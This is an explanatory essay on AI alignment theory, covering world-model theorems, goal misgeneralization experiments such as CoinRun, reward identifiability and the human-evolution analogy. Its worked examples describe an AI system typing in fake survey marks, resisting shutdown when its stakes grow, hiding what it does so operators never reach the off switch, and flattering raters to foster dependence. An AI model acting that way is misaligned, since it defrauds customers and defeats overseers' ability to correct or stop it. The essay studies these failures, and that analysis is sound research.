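Each push takes up two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then getting the right result) and the button takes one, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees the 35% figure to within 5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be just as accurate if its goals are about ten times as deep. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the error at depth 201 can be as large as about 1 percentage point, so a very competent agent could behave as though it never happened.

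Agents need to know how the world works when their goals take several steps, but not when they aim only at the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead can perform perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing about how likely its actions are to lead to different outcomes.

They also tried the method on trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. No matter how much training data an agent had, it failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The probabilities recovered from the agents' behaviour were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the formula suggests.

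The result bears on generalization because the proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of either-or goals. An agent that is good at these must hold the information needed for every other goal in the same world. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may be how large models develop abilities nobody trained them for. But they don't claim that the agent plans with the information, and the theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged world. They cite earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showing that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must also have learned what causes what, which takes strictly more knowledge.

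Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds the agent can't fully see. For the theorem to apply to an agent that acts partly at random, the agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, and the guarantee is looser. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also showed that choices between two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. The result for partly hidden worlds holds even if the agent sees nothing, because the goals refer to the real states, and the agent can do as well as possible by choosing a button and then wandering at random until the right things happen. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had limited time.

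Neither theorem addresses which goal an agent has. A planner works out what to do from a model of the world and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and a model of the world. Richens and colleagues work out the model of the world from behaviour and the goal. Their agent pursues whatever goal it is given, so their theorem does not cover a system that has acquired a goal of its own.

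### Three ingredients of open-ended learning

The agent in the theorem has finished learning, but Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, is more interested in systems that keep learning beyond their training data. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, could improve by playing against itself because its simulator contained the rules and could detect checkmate.

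Byrnes thinks this kind of progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them without limit, so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Evolution and science both do all three. Without selection, he says, a system fills up with plausible nonsense, and if it can't build on its good ideas, it makes no lasting progress however many it produces.

Selection can work by experiment, in which outside evidence shows whether an idea is right, or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Natural selection works entirely by experiment. Mathematicians built most of their subject by discernment, long before there were programs to check formal proofs. The model that spotted the bad logarithm before running its program also used something like discernment.

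Quintin Pope, who expects values to generalize well, puts more weight on experiment. He argues that a system can improve itself only where it is better at recognizing good outputs than at producing them, and that an AI could get far ahead of human science mainly by gathering new data very fast. If so, counting an AI's new datasets and training runs would show roughly how far it had advanced beyond human knowledge. Byrnes thinks this is nonsense. He argues that choosing experiments and interpreting their results takes discernment, which can improve with practice even without an external check. He points out that some scientists make far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that much published data has not yet been analyzed well. He gives no figures for this, but the history of science supports the point.

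### The loop in 2026

Early in 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not combine generation, selection and accumulation to any significant degree, though he said they might soon. He granted that they had some discernment, but objected that nothing they worked out changed them permanently. He also noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own.

That last remark now looks out of date, since AI systems have solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But a machine can check every step of a formal proof in mathematics, so we should expect success there if either Pope or Byrnes is right. Solving a problem also doesn't show whether a system accumulates anything, because that would require later results to build on earlier ones.

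A model can build on earlier work that is in its context, the text available to it, but people disagree about how far notes and longer contexts could replace permanent learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that they store information without building knowledge, and that no system of notepads would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between. It also expresses doubt that a model could criticize and extend a wholly new field of science just from having the textbook in its context. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks permanent learning will take more than a few years to solve, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. One attempt is the MIT work on absorbing new knowledge, in which a model learns to update its own weights.

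For now, most of the accumulation seems to happen through people, who can train each new model on what earlier ones produced. People also do much of the choosing. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help to improve AI, takes its framing from an essay that reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, and says that current systems are still poor at deciding which problems matter. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the survey doesn't offer this contrast as evidence for Byrnes's account. Still, it is roughly what his account would predict for systems that have had far more practice at tasks with checkable answers than at choosing tasks.

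*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tested how leading vision-language models make choices that have no correct answer. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from a batch, which the software then varied. Its users built up a large and varied collection. When the researchers put the models in the users' place, the results were clearly different in kind from what people had produced. This suggests that the models don't yet choose as people do when they have only taste to go on, though the difference isn't necessarily a failure.

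### Where nothing tests the answer

Byrnes lists moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and running a business as fields with no equivalent of a proof assistant. He imagines a cynic saying that people have made no appreciable progress in these fields for fifty years, except when a lost war or a bankruptcy forced it on them. He thinks this is partly true but goes much too far.

But the fields on his list differ in how readily results expose mistakes. In strategy and business, results do expose them, but late, after great damage, and with many causes mixed together. The model with the logarithm habit might also have learned to assume that opponents back down when threatened. If it advises a government to issue a threat and war follows, the assumption may have been false, or the threat may have come too late or not been credible. The model can't rerun the crisis to find out,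 as it could rerun the bridge. The problem is worse in moral philosophy, where a false theory of what people owe one another may never lead to a failed prediction.

Developers have the same difficulty in training. They can reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they can only hope that better reasoning spreads to fields where they can't check the answers. Byrnes passes on a report, without vouching for it, that early reasoning models trained on problems with known answers improved on new problems in science and mathematics but got slightly worse at poetry.

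So the pressure toward true beliefs is strong but uneven. It should be strongest in fields like physics and bioengineering, which Soares expects a dangerous system to master, because experiments there produce results fairly quickly. It should be much weaker for a question also on Byrnes's list, how to build and deploy advanced AI so that the future goes well.

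## Why the same correction leaves goals open

Bad arithmetic makes any goal harder to achieve, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to fix its arithmetic. A simple planner made of two separate parts is the easiest place to see why the goal itself isn't corrected in the same way.

One part is a model of the world, P, which gives the probability P(o | a) that outcome o will follow action a. The other is a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the planner prefers it. The planner gives each action the score

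score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

which is the average utility it expects, and takes the action with the highest score. Then it observes what happened. Its prediction error is the same kind of loss that trains a language model:

loss = −log₂ P(o | a)

U does not appear in this formula, so the loss is the same whether U ranks the actual outcome first or last. An adjustment that reduces the loss changes P but not U. This is one way to make precise what Soares meant when he called the goal a free parameter.

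Trainers can still influence U by rewarding some actions and penalizing others. But this feedback affects U only through the choices the system faces in training, and two different utility functions can rank the same option highest in every one of those choices.

### An option that training never offered

Suppose a company that sells washing machines trains an AI system to handle complaints. The system can get a customer's machine repaired (option A) or send an apology (option B). The company wants the system's goal to be satisfying customers, but training might instead produce a system whose goal is a high average on the customer survey. Customers give better marks when their machines work again, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 1 under either goal. A system with either goal therefore chooses A every time and earns the same reward.

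Later the company gives the system access to the survey database. This creates option C, which is to type in top marks.

| Option | Value if the goal is satisfied customers | Value if the goal is high marks |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the machine | 2 | 2 |
| B: apologize | 1 | 1 |
| C: type in top marks | 0 | 10 |

The system may be wrong about C at first. Suppose it estimates that an edit has only a 5% chance of going through, and a blocked edit scores 0 under either goal. If its goal is high marks, C scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it keeps repairing machines. If it then tries a few edits as an experiment and they work, it might raise its estimate to 90%. C now scores 9, and the system switches to it. If its goal is satisfied customers, C scores 0 at either estimate, so it keeps repairing machines. Correcting the estimate would make either system better informed, but only the one whose goal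 is high marks would turn to fraud.

Nothing that happens afterwards contradicts the goal of high marks. The marks are excellent and the washing machines are still broken, but a system with either goal would have predicted both facts. A manager might notice and retrain the system, but that correction would come from a person.

### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, have worked out how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, where action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The agent maximizes the total, in which a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each later step count for less.

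Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a designer can change a reward function in a particular way without changing the best behaviour. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and uses

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy through a corridor to a ward. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the ward, where its job ends, and nothing for anything else. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the new reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the corridor and 10 − 10 = 0 for reaching the ward. The trip is worth 9 at the start under either reward, because the old reward of 10 comes a step later and is discounted to 9. Turning back from the corridor gives −10, so the robot gains nothing by going in and out. It delivers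 the medicine under either reward, although anyone who read the new reward function might think its goal was to reach the corridor.

The trick works because the potentials cancel along any route, so the total reward for every route from the same starting point shifts by the same amount. The ambiguity is harmless, since the robot would behave the same way in any building. But Ng and colleagues found that these changes, together with multiplying the reward by a positive number, are the only ones guaranteed to keep the best behaviour the same when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Two goals that differ in some other way may agree throughout training and call for different behaviour elsewhere.

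*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about an agent's rewards, even with unlimited data. An observer who watches a perfect agent in a single environment learns which actions are best in each state and very little else. If the agent always picks A over B, the values of A and B might be 2 and 1, or 2 and minus a million. The rewards in states the agent never visits could be almost anything, as long as going there wouldn't increase its total reward.

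Comparisons can reveal much more. Suppose a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour at a time, and is more likely to make a mistake when their values are close. Under the standard formula for such mistakes, with its noise setting at 1, the person picks a stretch worth 1 more about 73% of the time and a stretch worth 3 more about 95% of the time, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because they would pick the better stretch however small the difference. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons with such mistakes, between all possible stretches, would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. The comparisons would still leave open the reward for anything that can't happen there, such as typing in top marks before the complaints system had access to the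 database.

They also proved that if the evidence reveals only each action's average reward, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the environment's rules have changed. Suppose the hospital has a faulty lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal chance. A reward of 1 for either floor averages 1 per ride, and so does a reward of 11 for the first floor and −9 for the second, so the robot has the same reason to take the lift under both. Then an engineer adjusts the lift so that it stops at the first floor 90% of the time. The averages are now 1 and 9, and other pairs of rewards that averaged 1 before the change could have made the new average any number. The result requires rewards that depend on where a step ends up, and someone who compared individual rides could have distinguished the two reward functions.

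These theorems concern an observer who tries to infer a goal. A trainer who can only score behaviour has much the same problem, since two goals that produce the same behaviour earn the same score. Most of the ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in its training environment, but it becomes a problem when an option like C appears after training. Skalse and colleagues note that evidence from several environments should reduce the ambiguity.

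### Preferences and mistakes

Real people are not perfect agents, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They wrote behaviour π as

p(R) = π

where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns it into behaviour, with all the person's biases and blunders. Without some assumption about p, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Watching more games wouldn't help, because the proof already allows the observer to know what the player would do in every position.

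Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what the chess player's goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the two explanations of the player are about equally simple, because two minus signs turn one into the other. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces this exact behaviour whatever the reward is. It is among the simplest because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else.

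An explanation that people would find sensible has to contain much more than the useless ones, such as how far an irrelevant number can shift the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. People do infer one another's preferences, and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

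This is a severe result, but it bears only indirectly on what an AI's training leaves open. The bad player and the deliberate loser make identical moves in every game, so an opponent who mistakes one for the other will never be surprised by a move. The difference matters to an assistant who wants to help the player and must decide whether to suggest good moves or bad ones. The result is therefore a problem mainly for developers who hope that an AI will learn what people value by watching them.

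### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents that kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

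The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. The 100,000 training levels varied widely, but the coin was at the end of every one.

The agent sometimes got the coin because coins often lie in the way. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it, and found that the trained agent did slightly better. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on the same design and found it 3.63% above this baseline. The paper suggested that an agent good at avoiding monsters and lava survives to bump into more coins, which would explain the difference even if the agent had no interest in coins.

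When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The trainers only had to separate the coin from the end of the level, without covering every position.

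The same correction worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though this now reduced its reward.

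The 2023 paper also reports that an agent using ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) learned to go for the coin. This agent kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, but got no information about reward there. It could learn from the new levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but without rewards it couldn't learn which one mattered. The preference for the coin presumably came from the people who designed the method, rather than from the agent's contact with the world.

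All of these agents were small networks that played games, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a large modern system will learn the wrong goal. But they show that a competent agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct.

### Correcting desires by current desires

A more sophisticated system might examine its own goals and try to improve them. Bushnaq argues that this won't help by default, because such a system can judge its goals only by its current desires.

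He imagines training data that is supposed to make an AI nice but gives slightly higher scores to answers that flatter the person doing the rating. The AI ends up valuing both things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. This is like the model that expected logarithms to start with a 2, in that training has again taught a mixture of something the trainers wanted and something they didn't. But that model has a reason to look for the error when its bridge simulation misbehaves. The AI has no such reason when it notices that it likes making people dependent, because by its own values this isn't a mistake.

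The AI may still decide to change. Bushnaq says that it might drop the sycophancy, drop the niceness, or blend the two into a new trait that leads to quite different behaviour in new situations. The outcome depends on what it already values and on incidental details of how it thinks. It might also want to have whatever values its trainers intended, but only if the trainers had first instilled that desire cleanly enough to override its other desires.

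The washing-machine system shows why a goal can be stable under reflection. Suppose its goal is high marks, it knows that its edits usually work, and it considers replacing that goal with satisfied customers. It must judge the replacement by its current goal. If it keeps the goal, it will choose C, which scores 9. If it replaces the goal, its future self will repair machines, which is worth only 2 in marks. So it keeps the goal. A system that wants satisfied customers also keeps its goal, because a future self that cared about marks would choose C, which the present system values at 0. Each system can examine its goal with perfect logic and approve of it. This is what Yudkowsky meant by multiple fixpoints.

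A calculation like this assumes a system with a single, definite goal. The AI Bushnaq describes has several conflicting goals, and reflection could change it a lot. He claims only that nothing outside the AI steers that change toward what its trainers wanted. He argues by example and reports no experiments.

### Restraints under pressure

So far the argument implies only that wrong goals tend to stay wrong. Soares also expects that planning will override restraints that training did instil, and a small example shows how that could happen.

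Suppose training has given a system an aversion to resisting shutdown, which subtracts 5 from the score of any plan that involves resisting. In training, the most the system ever loses by being shut down is an unfinished game worth 2. Resisting scores 2 − 5 = −3 and giving in scores 0, so the system always gives in. Later, it is in the middle of a project that it values at 100. Resisting now scores 100 − 5 = 95 and giving in still scores 0, so the system resists. The aversion is as strong as before, but the system has more to lose by being shut down. This hardly depends on what the project is, since staying in operation serves most goals.

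The trainers might have hoped for an unlimited aversion, so that the system would accept shutdown whatever was at stake. But as long as the stakes never exceed 2, an aversion of 5 produces the same behaviour as an unlimited one, so the trainers can't tell from the training record which one they have.

A restraint may also be a habit that plays no part in how the system scores plans, in which case planning can get around it. A system trained never to block an operator who reaches for the off switch can still choose a plan that gives the operator no reason to reach for it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. This can happen even if the system doesn't dislike the restraint, because it searches many plans for one that works, and plans that trigger the habit tend to fail.

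The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead a system's goals extend. A system whose only goal is to answer the present question well has little to gain by continuing to run afterwards, so an aversion of 5 might be plenty.

Instrumental goals can also replace the goals they serve, as Langosco and colleagues found in another maze. Their agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to always look for keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in the corner of the screen.

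### Objections

A critic can fairly point out that training leaves beliefs open too. Before the complaints system tried C, its experience was compatible with many beliefs about whether an edit would go through, and with different values for the result. If the goal is a free parameter because training didn't settle it, then so are many beliefs.

This is right, so the asymmetry can't lie in what the training data settle and must lie in what happens afterwards. A false belief about C is likely to fail the first time the system acts on it, but no outcome of C counts against the goal of high marks. The asymmetry is weaker where beliefs are rarely tested against reality, as in moral philosophy. It also helps a system less when the first test is irreversible. For example, a system that is wrong about whether an engineered virus will spread may find out only by releasing it.

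Another objection is that training doesn't leave goals open, because it favours simple solutions. There is good evidence for this bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, showing a clear preference for colour over shape that the rewards had not required. A developer might hope that the intended goal is also simple, and that training will find it once a few varied examples have ruled out cruder goals. The 2% of levels with a moved coin had roughly that effect.

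But the bias favours whatever is simple for the network, and in CoinRun the simple goal was to move right. The trainers also knew which two goals they needed to separate, while the washing-machine company might never have thought of C. Bushnaq adds that the intended goal may not even earn the best score. An AI with something like human empathy might waste time wondering whether the ten-millionth calculus problem was the best thing to be doing, so it would score lower than an AI with a stranger goal that kept it wholly absorbed in calculus. He is speculating, but his example suggests that a bias toward simplicity could strongly shape an AI's goals and still produce ones nobody intended, which Soares's argument allows for.

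The objection that seems hardest to answer is that real systems may not divide into a model and a goal. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence of this in the CoinRun agent. Its actor chose the moves, while its critic estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. It is hard to say what this agent's goal was, and its movement to the right may be better described as a habit.

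If a system is a bundle of habits like this, there may be no single U for training to leave unsettled. It is also less certain that prediction error never changes the goal. A neural network can use the same weights to predict and to choose, so a training step that corrects a belief may also change what the network tends to do. For example, a language model that learns to predict considerate people may become somewhat more considerate. The planner formula doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that beliefs and goals are separate. But it does suggest that something further would be needed for these side effects to move the network toward what the trainers intended.

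Pressure on restraints is also harder to predict in a system whose goals are a bundle of habits. A planner overrides an aversion because it compares the aversion with everything else it values, and a bundle of habits may never make that comparison. Soares would presumably reply that more capable systems will be more like planners. But he also remarks that humans do impressive things without being especially orderly thinkers, and that a system needn't go far down the capabilities well to do the same. So a system could be capable enough to be dangerous while its goals were still a tangle of habits, and the argument about planners applies least to that kind of system.

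## What human evolution shows about goals and concepts

People are capable enough to have reached the Moon, but their goals are messy. Natural selection, which produced their brains, resembles AI training in some respects. It favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a creature's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Genes that raised fitness became more common, much as gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss.

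Soares treats human evolution as the only real example of a process producing general intelligence. He argues that the skills carried over well but the goals did not. As evidence of the skills, he notes that animal records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rise sharply once humans appear. On goals, an ape ate because it was hungry and mated because it felt good, and it couldn't have worked out that either act spreads genes. People can work this out, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons, and they use contraception to have the pleasure without the children.

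As long as sex regularly led to children, an appetite for sex and a desire to spread one's genes produced much the same behaviour. With contraception, the two led to different behaviour, and most people turned out to have the appetite for sex rather than the desire to spread their genes. Contraception is like the washing-machine system's access to the survey database in this respect.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) uses hypothetical offers to test whether people want fitness. One is to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and install a module that calculates more accurately where food and safety lie. Another is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A person who cared only about fitness would be delighted by the second offer. Byrnes adds that such a person would bid their life savings for the chance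 to be a sperm donor.

According to a comment under Soares's essay, evolutionary psychologists have held a similar view since the late 1980s. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that animals have many specialized adaptations, which track things that used to go along with fitness, such as food, mates and kin. They rejected the idea that animals try to maximize fitness itself.

### A goal that nobody could have had

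Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that before the twentieth century no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make people want it. Similarly, a shepherd can teach a dog to keep sheep out of the barley but not to maximize the farm's profits, because the dog has no idea what profits are. If the price of barley collapses and the farmer would rather feed the crop to the sheep, the dog will keep chasing them away. Hunger and sexual desire are likewise substitutes for a goal that selection couldn't instill.

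A language model learns from an enormous amount of text about what people value before its developers train it to act on those values, so by then it probably has some usable concept of them. The developers can try to link its behaviour to that concept. Human evolution is not an example of this failing, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness to which their behaviour could be linked.

Soares's partial answer is that educated people now have the concept of fitness and still haven't adopted fitness as their goal. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their love of good food with calculations about reproduction. This is good evidence that understanding a goal doesn't make people pursue it. It is much weaker evidence about training, because people's desires were in place long before anyone had the concept, and selection has acted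 for only a few generations on people who understand it.

### Concepts the genome cannot find

Even if our ancestors had understood fitness, selection might not have been able to make them want it. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that the genome can't directly attach a desire or a fear to any learned concept. A person's concept of death, for example, forms as the brain learns, probably at a place in its network that the genome couldn't specify in advance. So the genome can't encode a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. By the same reasoning, it can't encode a detector for thoughts about one's family, or for the belief that someone is running a scam.

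The genome can make use of the senses because it determines where the nerve cells from the eye and tongue connect. Turner thinks it could, for example, wire up a crude detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

An engineer who wants an AI to value trees has the same difficulty. Even if the AI is sure to learn a concept of trees much like ours, nobody can write a program in advance that will find that concept in the trained network. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help here only if learners also stored their shared concepts in the same place. Turner considers whether the concept of a person might always form in a similar position in the brain relative to simpler concepts such as edges and shapes. But people blind from birth develop very different functional brain areas, so a circuit tied to the usual location would miss their concept of a person. Turner doesn't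 think such a circuit explains why people care about each other.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to critique this view. A comment under it argues that the reward system we inherit must be far simpler than an adult's desires, because humans have about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells.

Several replies to Turner propose that the genome reaches concepts indirectly. One describes a newly hatched chick, which has a simple inborn circuit that responds to any large moving thing that stays close by. This is nearly always a parent, so the chick learns to recognize and follow its parents, but it may follow a person or a glider if that is there instead. Turner answers that the chick can see the thing it follows, so the genome never had to locate a learned concept. He can't think of a similar signal that would reliably pick out the thought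 that someone is cheating.

Another reply starts from the systems that regulated hunger and fear in animals long before the cortex evolved. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict what those systems will do, so the thought of a dangerous stranger with a weapon comes with bodily fear. Turner agrees that he should have discussed this, but says he doesn't know of evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. His estimate of the chance that the genome can access several of the interesting ones never rose above 8%.

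Turner thinks this conclusion would be surprising and useful to AI alignment researchers. Most people care about others, so if the genome can't refer to other people directly, simple rewards and a lot of learning must be enough to produce the caring. A commenter on his essay who agrees expects developers to be able to guide an AI's values by similar indirect methods. Developers can also do things the genome can't, such as examining a network after it has learned its concepts or naming the concept they mean in plain English. But selection favoured the spread of genes and produced substitutes for that goal, such as love of family. Developers would need a method that produced the intended value itself.

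### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the premise of the comparison is wrong. Evolution contains two learning processes, one inside the other. Selection makes a small change to the genome once a generation. Within each lifetime, the brain learns from rewards and prediction errors, neither of which refers to genetic fitness.

Brains learn much faster than natural selection does. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. In most species nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies. Human culture passes some of it on, and if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than selection does. Pope says this is why human capabilities took off so suddenly. He sees no similar untapped gain for AI,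 because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete.

He also rejects the comparison between goals. Soares treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but a modern child learns from birth in a world with ice cream and telephones. On Pope's account, a forager and an office worker are like two models trained with the same code on different data, so the difference between them isn't an example of a trained system failing in a new setting.

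Pope says a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to build an inner learner whose training signal left out human values. The developer would then have to give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process and never intervene. Pope compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. He thinks learning within one human lifetime is a better guide to AI, though he adds in a footnote that it takes very little to be a better guide than evolution.

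His correction is a serious problem for arguments that use evolution to predict what a finished model will do after release. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim that a designer who chooses a learner's rewards to suit one environment may not get the same desires in another.

### The designer who came back

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to give detailed lessons about it. He compares the genome to the code developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to training. He then replaces natural selection with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who sets out 100,000 years ago to make humans with high genetic fitness.

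Ev gives humans a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. She makes injury painful and sugar pleasant, with the pleasure depending on how hungry the person is. She tests groups of them in the Africa of the time and adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

All the drives still work, but what people do with them surprises Ev. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she designed, or Adderall because they dislike the attention she designed. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, and they use it to explore imaginary worlds in video games. Byrnes notes that many new pleasures satisfy the drives more directly than the old ones did. He doesn't want to take cocaine himself, but he thinks cultures tend to drift toward such direct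 pleasures as their technology improves.

Ev also designed wasps and trees, which usually surprised her only when something outside them changed, such as the climate. Humans created most of their new conditions themselves by repeatedly producing ideas, choosing among them and building on the ones that worked. Byrnes expects an AI that can do this to surprise its programmers for the same reason, even if they designed its drives in full detail.

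One objection is that Ev should have predicted some of these surprises. Byrnes hopes AI developers will do better, but he thinks the surprises look predictable mainly in hindsight and that some developers will be careless. He takes more seriously the objection that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas people can supervise an AI while it runs. He doesn't think testing beforehand could give much confidence about a system that keeps learning, but he grants that close supervision would make a big difference.

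The story also doesn't solve the problem about concepts. Ev couldn't make fitness an explicit goal because nobody in her test environment knew what fitness was, so she had to rely on substitutes for it, as natural selection did. If developers can make what they intend a system's explicit goal, they are in a better position than Ev was.

### Did people stay on target?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that Ev should be thrilled with humans, even though they surprised her. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and on that measure humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. He says a real failure of alignment would have been people becoming too clever to reproduce and going extinct. If that were common, he argues, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died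 out, and we don't. The missing ruins are weak evidence, since they would also be missing if no other species had come close to human intelligence. In Cannell's view, Soares is complaining about one odd component of a system that works superbly.

Critics in the comments reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. They describe a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone. Suppose people average 2.4 surviving children when nobody carries the gene. Carriers always have 0.2 more than non-carriers, but as the gene spreads it lowers the average for both groups, by 0.8 once everybody has it. Because carriers always have more children than non-carriers, the gene spreads until everyone has it and averages 1.8 children, and the population shrinks. Selection favoured the gene at every step, so counting total copies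 is the wrong way to describe what selection was doing.

By the critics' measure, a couple who could raise six children but choose to have one are failing, and they may know it. Selection might eventually correct this, as groups that have few children shrink and others replace them. But that takes generations, and culture changes people's reasons for having children much faster.

Katja Grace uses a broader measure than Cannell. She argues that natural selection favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of existing for a very long time and perhaps settling other galaxies. But survival helps with almost any goal, so an intelligent species would probably seek it whatever else it wanted. Human survival is therefore poor evidence that a developer could give an AI a goal that doesn't help with almost any other goal.

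Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution ever had a single target. Selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin under some conditions and bacteria that don't under others, so fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a constant aim. He points out that people still like sweet food, sex and children. He accepts that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, but he does not accept that people's behaviour is now unrelated to what selection favoured.

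Much of this is compatible with what Soares says. He agrees that people care about their children, but asks whether they would stop if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. Most parents presumably wouldn't. In the ancestral environment, caring for children also passed on genes, but technology could separate the two completely. He thinks an AI that cared about human goods only in the way people care about fitness would produce a future with little value, because a powerful optimizer exaggerates small differences between goals. His prediction is about agents much more powerful than people are now, so neither Cannell's population figures nor today's birth rates can test it.

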